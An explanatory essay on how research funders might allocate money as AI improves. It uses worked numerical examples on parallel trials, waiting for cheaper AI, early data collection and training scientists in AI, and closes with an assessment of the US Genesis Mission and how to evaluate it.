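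A funder can still save time by running several trials at once. Suppose each candidate drug has a 10% chance of working and each trial takes two years. Testing one drug at a time takes 20 years on average to find one that works. Testing ten at a time takes about three years and costs about 50% more, because the funder pays for all ten trials in a group even when testing one at a time would have found a working drug after fewer. If AI can supply good candidates cheaply, running trials in parallel becomes more attractive.

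### Why the fastest field may not deserve the next dollar

To compare fields, a funder should multiply what an extra dollar returned before AI by the gain that AI allows. Take two invented fields:

| | Crystal design | Stroke care |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an extra dollar before AI | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| Gain from AI | 5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Value of an extra dollar with AI | $1.50 | $3.25 |

AI speeds up crystal design far more than stroke care, but the next dollar of research funding should still go to stroke care. AI would have to make crystal design almost 11 times as productive before the next dollar should go there instead.

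This result holds only if the old budget was badly divided. A funder who had divided it well would already have moved money from crystals to strokes until an extra dollar returned the same in both. The next dollar should then go to the field that gains more from AI. With a duplication parameter (ω) of 0.5, the best ratio of crystal design spending to stroke care spending would rise to about 15 times its old level. That shift is probably too large, because the formula gives the thousandth new crystal the same value as the first.

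Public funders also have to consider what companies will pay for. A field where AI works well attracts private money, so a government grant may duplicate work that would happen anyway. The Institute for Progress's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a critique of a US government AI programme, recommends that the government concentrate on basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid. It also argues for continuing to support fields that lack the data or instruments that AI needs.

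Following AI's successes too closely has another drawback. Research with AI covered a narrower range of topics and also led to less exchange among later researchers. Agrawal and colleagues report that engagement among papers citing AI work was 22% lower than among other papers. They leave open whether this is a sensible concentration on solvable problems or a loss of variety. A funder could guard against a loss of variety by reserving some money for questions that have little data so far.

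### Waiting for cheaper AI

Suppose a $10 million project will cost only $5 million if the funder waits a year. At a discount rate of 5%, $5 million in a year is equivalent to $4.76 million today, so waiting saves $5.24 million but delays the result by a year. The funder should start now only if having the result a year sooner is worth more than $5.24 million.

Each additional year of delay saves less money, even if the cost keeps halving. A second year saves $2.62 million and a third saves $1.31 million. If each year of having the result is worth $2 million, the funder should wait two years and then start.

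Few projects will halve in cost in a year, because AI does only part of the work. In Jones's example laboratory, doubling the productivity of every machine cuts the cost of a project by 19%, from $10 million to about $8.1 million, so waiting a year saves only $2.25 million. Uncertainty also reduces the expected saving. If the $10 million project is equally likely to halve in cost or stay at $10 million, the expected saving from waiting a year falls from $5.24 million to $2.86 million.

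AI can also make a project faster, but waiting for a faster system saves time only when a team can't switch systems partway through, for example because every measurement has to come from the same version. Suppose an analysis would take 36 months with today's AI, and next year's AI will work twice as fast. A team that waits a year finishes after 30 months (12 of waiting and 18 of work). A team that starts now and switches after a year finishes after 24 months, because the remaining two-thirds of the work takes 12 months instead of 24.

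With a fixed annual budget, the order of projects can matter more than whether to wait. Suppose a funder has $10 million a year for two years and wants to fund a clinical trial and a computer analysis. The trial will cost $10 million in either year, while the analysis will cost $10 million this year and $5 million next year. Either order delays one project by a year, but starting with the trial saves $5 million. The analysis should go first only if delaying it would do at least $5 million more harm than delaying the trial.

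### Work that should start early

A project can start in stages. Suppose it needs two years of data collection, costing $6 million, followed by an analysis that costs $4 million today. If the cost of the analysis halves each year, it will cost $1 million by the time the data are ready. The funder pays $7 million in total without delaying the result.

Data collection should also often come first because AI needs the data. Agrawal and colleagues credit Demis Hassabis with three conditions that make a scientific problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible combinations, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data. Funding data collection can therefore open a whole field to AI. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that, according to the Institute for Progress, began at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The collection began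 decades before DeepMind built AlphaFold, and later spending on computers could not have replaced the experiments that determined those structures.

Studies that need a fixed amount of time are the strongest candidates for an early start. Cheaper AI won't shorten a study that has to follow patients for ten years. Building laboratories and instruments also takes years, and so does getting permission to use medical records.

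Data collected early can turn out to be the wrong data, since nobody knows exactly what future AI systems will need. A funder can reduce this risk by paying to store samples as well as measurements. Frozen blood from today's patients would let researchers in 2036 measure something nobody thinks to measure now.

### Training scientists to use AI

A laboratory with excellent AI may gain little if nobody there knows how to use it. In a 2025 draft of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues model a workforce of ordinary scientists and scientists trained in AI. AI can help with a fraction k of the research tasks, but only in the hands of trained scientists, who make up a fraction e of the workforce. With k fixed, output per scientist is proportional to:

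(e/k)^k × [(1 − e)/(1 − k)]^(1−k)

If AI can help with 40% of tasks, the formula gives:

| Share of scientists trained in AI | Output, compared with the highest possible | Pay of a trained scientist, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 6 times |
| 20% | 90% | 2.7 times |
| 40% | 100% | The same |

Raising the share of trained scientists from 10% to 20% increases output by 23%, but going from 20% to 40% adds only 11%. Beyond 40%, the extra trained scientists would do ordinary work, so more training would add nothing until AI could help with more tasks.

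The main result is that each improvement in AI is worth more when more scientists can use it, and the pay column shows why. If trained scientists cost six times as much as others, a laboratory should give them a new task only if AI makes them more than six times as productive at it. When a fifth of scientists have the training, they cost 2.7 times as much as others, so the threshold falls to 2.7. If AI makes trained scientists eight times as productive at each newly possible task, extending it to another 1% of tasks raises total output by about 0.3% when they cost six times as much and 1.1% when they cost 2.7 times as much.

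The model leaves out the cost of training and assumes that new AI tools spread instantly. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that AI is becoming easier to use, as ChatGPT showed, which reduces the need for expensive training. They also worry that students who rely on AI to write, code and solve problems may not develop the judgement that makes them good scientists. The best approach for a funder might therefore be to train people thoroughly in their own field and teach them AI in short courses that it can update every year, since a long course in today's tools could be out of date before the students graduate.

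### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). Darío Gil, who directs the programme, applies this target to all of the country's trillion-dollar annual R&D spending, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

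Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year, but this may understate the task. If productivity means economic growth per researcher, as Bloom and colleagues define it, it has been falling by about 5% a year. To offset that decline and still double productivity, AI would have to make research about 3.3 times as productive after ten years as it would otherwise be. If all the machines in Jones's example laboratory became ten times as good, they would have to take over about 12% of the tasks people do now to double the laboratory's progress, and about 40% to increase it 3.3-fold.

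The Genesis Mission is paying for several of the inputs that AI needs. It is building a shared platform where researchers can use AI models, computing power and data from the national laboratories. It also aims to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Its pilot fellowship is a four-year doctorate that combines AI with a field of science or engineering, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*.

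In July 2026 the Energy Department showed a recorded demonstration of the Genesis Mission platform and announced awards to 278 teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on building nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. Most of the others are small first-phase projects. Teams in this phase must test whether AI speeds up discovery or improves predictions and experiments, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

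By November the programme had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. About 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion, and companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. These figures measure inputs, so they don't show whether research has become more productive, and it would be surprising if they could after one year.

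Even the combined $7.5 billion is less than 1% of what the country spends on R&D in a year. The programme can therefore double the productivity of the country's R&D only if many researchers outside it adopt its tools and methods. That is a stronger reason to fund shared data and careful tests of what works than to fund dozens of separate projects.

The Institute for Progress criticises the programme for spreading itself over 26 challenges and giving many of them no measurable goal. The nuclear challenge is an exception, as it aims to halve schedules and cut operating costs by more than 50%. MeriTalk reports that Gil and the laboratory directors have declined to judge success by a single outcome. This is reasonable for a programme that covers both fusion and biology, but each project could still have its own measure.

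Because many proposals were rejected, the department could test whether the programme works by comparing teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly missed one. Winners receive both money and AI, so this comparison alone would not show which helped. To separate the two effects, the department could randomly choose some winning teams to receive the money a year before they get access to the platform.
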